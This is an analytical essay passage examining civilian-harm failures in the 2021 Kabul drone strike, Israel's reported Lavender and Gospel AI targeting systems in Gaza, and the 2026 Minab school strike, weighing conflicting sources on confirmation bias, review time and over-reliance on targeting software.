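On the day of the strike, Central Command said it was confident it had hit the target. It said "significant secondary explosions" were a sign that the car had held a large amount of explosives, and that it had no indications of civilian casualties. About six hours after the strike, it acknowledged that civilians might have died. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous".

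Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021) describes separate investigations by the New York Times and the Washington Post that challenged this account. The New York Times found one dent in a nearby gate but no blown-out walls, which a second explosion would probably have caused, according to The Times of Israel's *US drone strike mistakenly targeted Afghan aid worker carrying water*. Ahmadi's relatives counted ten dead, while officials had acknowledged three.

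On 17 September McKenzie accepted that the strike was a mistake and that as many as ten civilians had died. He now thought the fireball had most likely come from a propane tank behind the car. Central Command's first inquiry also could not rule out the car's fuel tank as its source. The officials who cited the fireball as evidence of a bomb made the same kind of error as the analysts who saw explosives in the boot, because both groups already expected to find explosives.

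By January 2022 the Times had also obtained the drone video. In a radio interview carried by SDPB (2022), Times reporter Azmat Khan went through the footage and described a man doing his job.

A year later the newspaper used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation. Six of nine witnesses said they had learned soon after the strike that it might have killed civilians, one of them within about 20 minutes. Analysts believed within three hours of the strike that three children were dead, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

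These records show that Central Command had reason to doubt its public account almost from the start, but the military withdrew it only after 19 days and two newspaper investigations. The records do not prove that Milley knew about the children, and someone could believe that civilians had died and still think the car had been a real threat.

### What the inspector general found

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin wanted a second investigation by someone outside the strike's chain of command. Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike, and reported in November 2021. His full report is classified. A one-page summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation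 of law.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. It differs from automation bias because the belief can come from any source, including a reasonable first guess. Said thought the initial interest in the Corolla was reasonable. He believed the intelligence was probably sound and that the mistake was connecting it to "that house and that car".

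McKenzie disagreed about the house, insisting that this first compound was definitely associated with ISIS-K. He said militants fired rockets at the airfield from there or nearby the next day. If he was right, Ahmadi had an innocent reason to visit a dangerous address, but if Said was right, the surveillance may have started in the wrong place. The public documents do not show which account is correct.

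The teams operating the drones could pass extra context to the strike cell only through a secure chat, where a typed doubt is easy to overlook when reports of new threats keep arriving. According to The Truth International, Said thought better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike.

The Pentagon investigator called the result an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). He also called the cell's conclusion "not unreasonable" (quoted in Dawn, *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10*). The Intercept (2021) was harsher, arguing that the evidence behind such strikes is often "razor thin".

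Said's judgement is easier to accept for the morning than for the afternoon. A white Corolla at a suspected ISIS-K compound deserved attention. The cell then became more confident, though it seems to have learned very little that would distinguish a bomber from an aid worker.

### How more footage strengthened a mistake

McKenzie said that over the course of a day "you begin to build probabilities", and that the "cumulative force" of the intelligence led to the strike. Observations can raise the probability of a theory only if they are more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. A man fetching water is about as likely to load containers into a car as a bomber is, so seeing this should have changed the estimate very little.

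Suppose a car has a 1 per cent chance of carrying a bomb, and analysts then watch the driver run eight ordinary errands. If they assume each errand is twice as likely when the car is carrying a bomb, the odds double eight times and the chance rises to about 72 per cent. If they recognise that the errands are equally likely with or without a bomb, the chance stays at 1 per cent however long they watch. The numbers are invented, but they show how a small error of interpretation can grow as analysts watch more footage.

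The number of reports also made coincidences more likely. If each of 60 reports had an independent 5 per cent chance of matching something an innocent driver did that day, there would be about a 95 per cent chance of at least one match. The 11:19 unloading may have been such a coincidence.

This is a serious problem for overcollection, which is supposed to help reviewers reject false alarms. In Kabul, the extra footage gave analysts more material to fit to a belief they already held. Collecting so much on one wrong lead also occupied drones, leaving the cell less capacity to track whoever was preparing the rockets. McKenzie said the cell tracked many other people that day but none as closely, because its resources were limited.

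The footage contained evidence against the theory, including the child, and without the footage investigators would have found it much harder to reconstruct the day. But the analysts were unlikely to learn who Ahmadi was from another hour of the same overhead view. They might have learned it from the name of the organisation at his office. McKenzie said the military "now" knew that the building housed the charity, which suggests the cell did not know it at the time.

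### Red teams and what changed afterwards

Said's public summary recommends procedures to reduce confirmation bias, wider sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike. A common way to reduce confirmation bias is a red team, a group whose job is to argue against the strike, though the summary does not name a specific procedure.

A red team in the Qatar cell could have started work at 8:52, when the car first appeared. It could have asked who occupied each building, and what the analysts would expect to see if the driver were an ordinary employee. When the men loaded the boot, it could have asked what distinguished the containers from water jugs. One member could have done nothing but watch the courtyard for bystanders, since everyone else was concentrating on the car.

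A red team that sees only the same video as the strike team can suggest that the jugs hold water but cannot prove it. A commander who hears objections to every strike may also learn to discount them. A red team would be more useful if it could order checks, such as identifying the charity's office, and if the commander had to answer its objections before firing. These steps would take time in a real emergency, and some commanders would reasonably worry about losing a target.

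Public documents do not make clear how much the military changed. In December 2021 Austin approved improvements to strike operations proposed by the heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command. *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021) reports that neither general recommended discipline and no one was punished. McKenzie, one of the two generals, was therefore advising on the consequences of a strike for which he had publicly accepted full responsibility.

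In January 2022 Austin gave the Pentagon 90 days to produce a plan for reducing civilian harm. Hegseth's later cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff may have ended any safeguards that relied on that staff.

### The argument from an imminent threat

The military's main defence is that the cell could not wait. Said pointed out in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* that he had weeks to study data the cell had to absorb in hours. A bomber had just killed more than 180 people, and the rockets fired the day after the strike showed that the danger was real. If the Corolla had held a bomb and the cell had let it go, the same officers would have had to explain why they hesitated.

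This explains why the cell accepted more risk than usual, but not the whole failure. McKenzie said that "this was not a rushed strike". Later in the same briefing he said that his forces lacked "the luxury of time", by which he meant that they could not study the driver's pattern of life, his normal routine over several days. Eight hours was too short for that, but probably long enough to find out what was in an office building.

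The cell had little time in the last two minutes, partly by its own choice. The car was parked, and at 60 kilometres an hour it would have needed about three minutes to reach the airport. A longer look at the courtyard might have revealed the children. The cell could reasonably fear that the car would move again and that a later strike would hit people in the street, but striking immediately also meant firing into a crowded residential area.

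McKenzie said future strikes in Afghanistan would allow more time and probably follow a higher standard. Said's recommendations likewise covered only urgent, defensive strikes in cities. The Center for Civilians in Conflict wanted changes to American targeting everywhere, and on this point it has the better argument. Several days of surveillance would give analysts a fuller picture, but it would also show them many more errands that they could misread.

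### Information, authority and records

The reviewers had several kinds of intelligence, but nobody on the ground and apparently no source that could identify the driver. They used the reports to interpret the video and then treated the video as confirming the reports, so the two were not independent checks.

The cell's commander had the authority to refuse to fire or to wait. The drone support teams could only offer comments, and the public summary does not say whether any of those teams objected.

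The records are unusually detailed for a single drone strike, but they mostly concern one car. In its *Project Announcement* (2021), a separate Pentagon watchdog, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, said it would examine the targeting process and the reporting of casualties. It finished in August 2022, and the results are classified. The military has not published how many other vehicles the cell followed that week, or why it decided not to attack them. Those cases would show whether its reviewers often rejected weak leads, or whether the Corolla was the first one they followed long enough to become convinced.

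## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The war in Gaza followed the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. In the first weeks of the war, an Israeli intelligence officer reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person that software had marked as a militant, whereas the strike cell in Kabul had watched one car for eight hours two years earlier.

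Lavender and the Gospel only made recommendations, so a person was involved before every strike. Most public knowledge of the systems comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Both investigations rely mainly on anonymous intelligence officers, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies their central claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

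### Buildings, people and homes

According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people by their suspected affiliation with armed groups. A third program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts an officer when they enter their family home.

In 2019 the IDF set up a unit of several hundred people to produce targets with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said it generated 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas in the past staff had at times produced 50 a year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) calculates an annual increase of 72,900 per cent, but notes that the figure compares targets produced, not strikes. The 2021 operation lasted only 11 days, however, so Kochavi's rate would give a total of about 1,100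 targets, equal to 22 years of output at 50 a year.

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) describes how the software scores people. The military gives it data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learns which characteristics they share. It then looks for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone above it becomes a potential target.

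A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests characteristics such a system could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Nobody outside the military has a full list of what Lavender uses. If it uses these characteristics, war would make them less reliable, because people who have fled their homes also change addresses and borrow phones.

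In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), computer scientist Rainer Rehak says Lavender uses positive-unlabeled learning. This method trains a model on confirmed members of one group and a much larger number of people whose status is unknown. It suits an army that has files on militants but no list of confirmed civilians. But the training data cannot directly show how often the model mistakes a civilian for a militant, so somebody has to check a sample by hand.

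The confirmed examples used to train Lavender may have been wrong too. A source who worked with the team that trained it told +972 Magazine that the data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He did not consider them militants, and he thought their inclusion made the software more likely to mark other civilians.

### What the officers claimed

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Some knew targeting from earlier operations and were less able to describe the new war. The six officers in the magazine's April 2024 report had all served in the war and used AI to generate targets. Several of the best-known claims come from just one of them, a senior officer the magazine calls B.

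| Claim | Who made it | What they were placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Staff "are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate" | One source in the 2023 report | Worked in the AI targeting unit |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | Used AI to generate targets; B. called this the peak of a changing number |
| About 10 per cent of the marks were wrong | B. and other officers, number not given | Knew of an internal check on several hundred names |
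| Officers lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets | B. alone | Used Lavender under pressure to find targets |
| A review took about 20 seconds | B. alone | Described his own work |
| Reviewers checked only that a junior target was male | B. and other officers, number not given | B. did these checks himself |
| Strikes on junior targets could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians | Two officers, one for each figure | Served in the war; not necessarily involved in setting the limit |

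B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at the officers to bring more targets. When the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began marking police officers and civil defence staff. B. thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them, because they did not really endanger soldiers.

A 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University gives some support to B.'s account of the threshold. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that rated people by their likeness to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." This shows that officers could adjust the threshold in a system of this kind, but not that they lowered it to meet demand. The same pressure affected a different program, the home-tracking system. Another officer told the magazine that he once added about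 1,200 people to it on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

A low threshold in Project Maven was meant to give analysts more possible targets to examine. According to B., a lower threshold in Lavender put more people on a list for attack without giving reviewers a better way to remove those listed by mistake.

Checking a target's sex was quick because the reviewer only had to listen to a voice. If it was a woman's, the reviewer assumed the software had made a mistake, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. But the check could not catch cases where a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, which B. said accounted for most of Lavender's errors.

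The officers' accounts conflict on timing. According to the magazine's sources, the military approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another source said that a few weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza, the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. The officers may have worked in different places or be describing different phases. Their accounts don't show how many of the 37,000 the military attacked, but the number is probably much lower.

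### The Israeli military's denial

Fortune (2024) notes that +972 Magazine shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's own Lavender story was not independent confirmation. In a detailed reply to the Guardian, the IDF said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives "or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, which gave analysts up-to-date information about members of armed groups. The IDF said Lavender was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack.

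The IDF says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's additional restrictions. It says staff must also assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target. The military denied having "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". It separately told +972 Magazine that its software was an auxiliary tool for officers who build the case against a target.

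In June 2024 the IDF gave a similar account of the Gospel. The software combined intelligence and directed analysts to objects that might be connected to armed groups. Analysts then had to investigate each suggestion themselves and get an authorised officer's approval.

The claim that the IDF does not try to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the Tel Aviv lecture, in which the speaker said the military had used its rating software in May 2021. He may have been describing a program that came before Lavender, and he too insisted that people make the decisions.

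The word "database" is less of a contradiction than it seems, because a database can hold a score for each person. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The main disagreement is over what analysts did with the information. The IDF cites the rules, while the officers describe a practice that would have broken them. If the officers are right, the rules either were not enforced or did not apply to junior targets. Resolving this would require records of how analysts applied the rules.

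### The dispute over *NAZA*

In September 2026 Rachel Szor and Yuval Abraham, the journalist who had reported on Lavender for +972 Magazine, released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. It draws on interviews with 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence officers. *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (News, 2026) reports that some interviewees describe AI systems that identified large numbers of suspected low-ranking Hamas members, whom the military then bombed at home at night. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional.

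The film strengthens the earlier reports less than the figure of 24 suggests. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the interviewees discuss different subjects, from AI targeting to soldiers who allegedly burned homes, and that the film does not independently verify their testimony. The directors did not ask the IDF for a response before releasing it. Some interviewees may have been sources for the earlier reports, which would make their agreement with those reports less significant.

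The IDF first objected that nobody could verify who the interviewees were or even whether they had served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary wins Special Jury Prize in Venice with Gaza war claims*. Two weeks later, a military official said that targeting had seven stages and that all the interviewees had served in the first, without access to the others, according to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the interviewees could not be identified, though the official may have inferred their role from what they described.

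The military also issued a longer rebuttal, which JNS reported in *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*. The IDF said that intelligence officers identify potential targets, other staff plan the strikes and operational commanders decide whether to attack. It denied that its rules automatically allowed a strike on a junior militant when 20 civilians were at risk, and again described Lavender as a database that assists analysts.

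*Documentary alleging Israel committed wanton killing in Gaza gets standing ovation* (Danan, 2026) reports that most of the film's interviewees were intelligence officers who worked remotely. One of them described authorising strikes on homes with families inside. The Guardian, which produced the film, said the participants included people involved in operations and final authorisation. An opinion article in The Jewish Chronicle, *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, replies that this statement does not show whether those people gave the testimony about final decisions.

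That is a fair objection to what the film claims about why commanders approved strikes. It matters much less for Lavender, because intelligence officers decide whether a name belongs to a militant. A planner or lawyer might later stop a strike because too many civilians were in the house, yet never ask whether the man on the list was a fighter. If later staff did reopen that question, the IDF could show how often they rejected a target for mistaken identity.

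### Wrong names and analyst-hours

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it, or about one in 600 of the civilians in Gaza. The software could have correctly left out more than 99.8 per cent of civilians and still marked thousands, because civilians heavily outnumbered militants.

The estimate is rough. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone would give a plausible range of about 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes. The sample may also have used a different threshold from the one that produced 37,000 names. Suppose 25,000 names came from a strict setting with 10 per cent errors, and a looser setting added 12,000 names with 30 per cent errors. The list would contain 6,100 mistakes, although a sample drawn from the strict setting would still show 90 per cent accuracy.

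The 10 per cent error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as an error. The magazine says they looked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. A police officer could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. If the checkers counted such people as correctly identified, the share of names that were not lawful targets would have been higher than 10 per cent.

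At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take about 206 hours, so ten analysts could finish in less than three eight-hour days. Spending an hour on each name would take 37,000 hours, about a month's work for 100 analysts on 12-hour shifts. That is a lot of work during a war, but possible for an army whose AI targeting unit alone had several hundred people.

B.'s workload also suggests he could have taken longer. He said he did "dozens" of checks a day. Even 60 would have taken only 20 minutes, so he could have spent several minutes on each if he had no other urgent work. He probably had other duties, and the magazine does not say how long they took. Still, his figures fit a decision to keep the checks short better than they fit a queue so long that he had to rush.

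### Why some officers trusted the software

B. did not regard Lavender as a mistake. He said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, he said, and the machine did its work "coldly". Angry and grieving reviewers may well make more errors than software, and an extra hour with the file might only have given them time to find reasons to approve the target.

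Another officer said it was not worth using time and personnel to check a junior militant, because "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". The older procedure required a lengthy investigation of each person, which worked when the list contained a few dozen senior commanders. The IDF considers any member of an organised armed group a lawful target. On that view, omitting junior fighters from the list left people free to attack Israeli soldiers.

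These are serious arguments for using software to find names, but weaker ones for skipping the check afterwards. The military measured Lavender's 90 per cent accuracy by having intelligence staff review a sample by hand, so it treated their judgement as the correct answer. No comparable error rate for the older procedure is public, so B.'s belief that the software did better is untested.

Lavender's overall accuracy is also weak evidence about any one person. Another source recalled that officers could go ahead without being sure the software was right about a particular name, because its results were good enough overall. But someone who scores just above the threshold is more likely to have been misidentified than someone who scores near 100. The presumption of civilian status in Additional Protocol I, to which Israel is not a party, applies to each person separately. The IDF has not tried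 to defend the practice these officers describe by citing Lavender's overall accuracy, and it could not, because its own directives also require an individual examination.

### The review on each account

By the officers' account, the reviewer had very little independent information. B. had a voice recording that was not part of the score, but he used it only to tell a man from a woman. Officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had marked someone. By the IDF's account, analysts had to confirm the identification independently. That would be a proper check if they used sources that Lavender had not already combined, but a database that cross-references many kinds of intelligence leaves fewer such sources.

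The enemy did not force the military to rush its checks, as an incoming missile would. An alert that a man had arrived home might leave only a short window for the strike, but the military could check his identity earlier, while his name was waiting in the tracking system. E. said the military eventually stopped attacking junior militants mainly to save bombs. It could therefore slow down when it wanted to conserve something.

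Some reviewers could stop a strike because of the expected civilian harm. B. said the permitted number of civilian deaths fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. With the limit at five, he found it hard to attack, because a whole family at home would exceed it. This suggests the limit prevented some strikes. None of the officers describes rejecting a man because the evidence against him was too weak, and the sources said the army had essentially asked them to treat Lavender's classifications as orders. Under the IDF's rules, an analyst who could not verify a target would have had the authority and the duty to reject it.

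Public records do not show which account is closer to the truth. The IDF says its procedures led staff to demand more intelligence in some cases, and that it has reviewed hundreds of incidents from the war. It has not published how many of Lavender's names its analysts rejected, or why. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, an openly anti-Israel report from Turkey's state broadcaster, summarises a later +972 investigation that counted only about 150 cases examined by August 2026. The two figures may cover different kinds of review.

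The same summary includes a more damaging allegation, that when the military killed someone an algorithm had marked, it automatically recorded that person as a terrorist. If so, a man bombed because he had borrowed his brother's phone would count as a success for Lavender. Later checks that relied on those records would overstate Lavender's accuracy, and so would any new version of the software trained on the same records.

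## The Minab school strike and the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. The school shared a block with buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. American targeting data still listed the school as an IRGC facility.

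The dispute over Gaza is about how officers checked names that software had suggested. People had classified the Minab site years before the war, and software came in later, when Central Command staff were turning a long list of known sites into a plan for the first day. Nobody who handled the strike appears to have doubted that the building was military.

The fullest account of the strike is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. It relies on anonymous officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, so much of the public account comes from leaks.

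### Counting the dead

The death tolls differ, partly because some cover only pupils and others cover everyone killed:

- Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students died, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*.
- Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).
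- The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
- Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* cites reports of more than 168 civilians, most of them young girls.
- Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a CNN report, gives more than 170.
- Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).
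- Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) gives the range of Iranian claims as 168 to 180.

The ambassador's figure probably includes adults as well as pupils, since the two most detailed counts put the number of children at just over 120. The Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objected in March that only sources tied to the regime had confirmed any toll. Drop Site's reporters later interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, which partly answers her objection.

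Accounts also differ on the time between the missiles. A photo caption in Fox News' report puts two strikes about 40 minutes apart, but Drop Site's witnesses say the second came quickly after the first. A munitions consultant told Reuters that several strikes had hit the school and compound at nearly the same time. If the gap was 40 minutes, somebody might have had time to see what the first missile had done.

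### How the school stayed on the target list

The IRGC compound was probably on a list of Iranian targets that the United States had compiled over decades, according to former military leaders interviewed for the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Central Command maintains the list and military lawyers examine it. The compound's naval buildings were a lawful target, according to Just Security, and the factual dispute concerns the school building, which had once belonged to the base.

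Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was separated from the base and had its own walls and entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a public website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 recorded them in a digital tool that had no connection to the main military intelligence database, which staff use to develop targets. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes this record as a note saying the building was a school, while the Los Angeles Times mentions only remarks about modifications. Remarks about new walls would have called for a closer look, but a note saying the building was a school should have been enough to remove it from the target list.

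According to the New York Times, Central Command officers set the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, citing the same newspaper, reports that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls and playground markings had appeared. Old imagery would then only partly explain the strike, because even these pictures should have shown signs of a school. Either nobody recognised the signs or nobody compared the pictures with the database label.

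### The checks before the strike

According to The Decoder, military staff reviewed the building more than once over the years without correcting the label in its entry. Lawyers would have removed a known school from the target list, but they relied on the same entry. The no-strike list could have protected the school only if somebody had added it. A similar gap contributed to NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

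Human reviewers would also have looked at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti's sources said a reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally ask for computer-vision software to compare new and old satellite images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. This process was weak because the check most likely to reveal a change took place only if a person already suspected one.

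Another check, by civilian-harm specialists, did not require anyone to doubt the intelligence. These specialists map where civilians live, work and study, estimate how many may be present, and look for less dangerous ways to strike. They start with the civilian surroundings, whereas most intelligence requests start with the enemy. A specialist who began by listing Minab's schools might have found this one without questioning the target database.

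No such specialist reviewed the site. The Pentagon had formalised its civilian-harm programme in 2022, after the Kabul strike. The programme had about 200 staff, roughly 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, a repost of ProPublica's reporting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff across a number of teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although an earlier command memo put it at 16, perhaps because it counted different posts. The command restored only a few positions during the war.

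The review was missing partly because of the cuts, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that the command had also decided not to involve the remaining staff in planning. The review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have raised questions about the school. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Bryant had lost his own job in the cuts, as ProPublica notes, but his criticism does not depend on his old team's role, because checking what a building is used for is an ordinary part of targeting.

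### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An article in War on the Rocks, a site on military affairs, divides the day by 1,000 to get about 86 seconds per targeting decision. Nobody measured this, and it is a poor guide to how long reviewers spent, because several teams can work at once and much of the review of fixed sites happens before the first day.

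Before the war, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack, and officials in the inquiry said the order shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff used to spend hours working on lists of proposed targets, including assessing how well each one served the operation's aims. With Maven Smart System, they did much of this work in several minutes.

Spending an hour checking each site would have been possible. For 1,000 targets, that is 1,000 hours of work, which 42 people on 12-hour shifts could finish in two days. Central Command may not have had 42 suitable people free, and the number of reviewers is not public. But 42 people is a small number for an operation of that size, and the command could have started earlier with buildings that had been on its list for years.

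The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, the language model used in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure may be the number of targets hit rather than the number the model proposed. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff entered the school site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The software may therefore have helped move an old error to the top of a list, but it did not discover the school.

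### Human error or the pace of AI

Albergotti's sources blame intelligence staff, who they say missed the changes in the images and either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti writes that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than a human-led system. Military Times reports that Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, also saw signs of a targeting failure rather than an AI malfunction. He had no inside knowledge of the strike, so his opinion adds little.

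The other explanation is that fast, software-assisted planning weakened the checks. Officials in the inquiry said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies. The officials did not know why staff expected this. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the firm was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

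Both explanations can be true. The wrong label came from people, and without it the school would not have been a target. The pace of planning might explain why nobody corrected the label before the strike. Albergotti's article also quotes Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, on the danger of "short-circuiting critical human review".

The earlier reviews are evidence against speed as the main cause, because staff had approved the same entry during years of peace. Central Command also already had a great deal of AI, which did not flag the error. AI could have caught it only if someone had set it to look for this kind of change.

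Palantir has since done roughly that. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Maven can now review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, and that it has already caught some. This supports Albergotti's view of what software can do, but it also suggests that staff before the strike were relying on a check that Maven did not perform. Outsiders cannot tell how good the new check is without knowing how many errors it misses and how many false alarms it raises.

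The public accounts do not show that a chatbot chose the school, though some critics have gone further than the evidence. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, raised a fair question in October when they wrote that the public had a right to know if the military had killed the children on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot".

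### Evidence that could settle the question

Maven's records for the site would be the most useful evidence. They could show who opened the entry before the strike, how long each person spent on it, which images they saw, and whether the software or a person moved the school onto the first day's list. If reviewers had recent pictures but closed the entry within seconds, haste or misplaced trust would be the better explanation. If they studied the entry carefully and it contained nothing newer than the old label, the main problem would be the intelligence they received.

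The database's history should also show when staff reviewed the entry and whether they looked at new images or only reread the old text. Investigators could compare the school with other sites on the list and find out how many targets reviewers removed in the last two days and why.

An experiment could test the two counterfactual claims. Analysts who do not know about Minab could review the original file among many others, some under time pressure and some without it. If both groups approved the school equally often, more time alone would not have saved it. Engineers could also run the image-comparison software on the pictures available before the war. Outsiders can already try part of this with commercial images, but they cannot reproduce what the reviewers saw.

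The internal records are not public, and the official inquiry has moved slowly. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and Reuters reported within days that investigators thought this likely. President Trump nevertheless said on 7 March that Iran had done it. Hegseth then announced a command investigation under a general from outside Central Command. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Sputnik's summary adds that the final phase had not begun.

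By September, officials were saying that the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. As of early December, the report does not appear to be public.

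Congress has tried to force the Pentagon to release its final report. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of its completion, but the Pentagon could delay this indefinitely by never declaring the report complete. The Senate committee applied more pressure by limiting Hegseth's travel funds until he releases it, according to Amnesty International USA (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027 and can then issue subpoenas, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.

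The only official body to have published a conclusion about the strike is a UN fact-finding mission. In September it said that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, though an administration official told the Los Angeles Times that the United States "does not target civilians".

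### When nobody registers doubt

A deferral rule needs a trigger, such as a low confidence score, an analyst's question or an estimate of civilian deaths above the commander's limit. None of these seems to have been present at Minab. The school entered Maven as a known IRGC site, and no public account mentions a low confidence score. If planners counted the building as military, their estimate of civilian harm would have left out the children.

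The rule calls for human review only when the apparent chance of error exceeds a limit, so it cannot catch an error when that chance appears to be zero. With the invented figures used earlier for Project Maven, a person should review any case with less than a 99.9 per cent chance of being a valid target. A database entry that staff treat as certain would not be reviewed, even if it were wrong.

But an entry can lose certainty as it ages. Suppose that 1 per cent of military buildings change to civilian use each year. After seven years without a new check, an entry that was once certain would have about a 93 per cent chance of still being right. Even if only one building in 1,000 changed each year, the chance would fall to 99.3 per cent, still low enough for a review. The software could flag the entry using only the date of the last proper check, without having to recognise a school.

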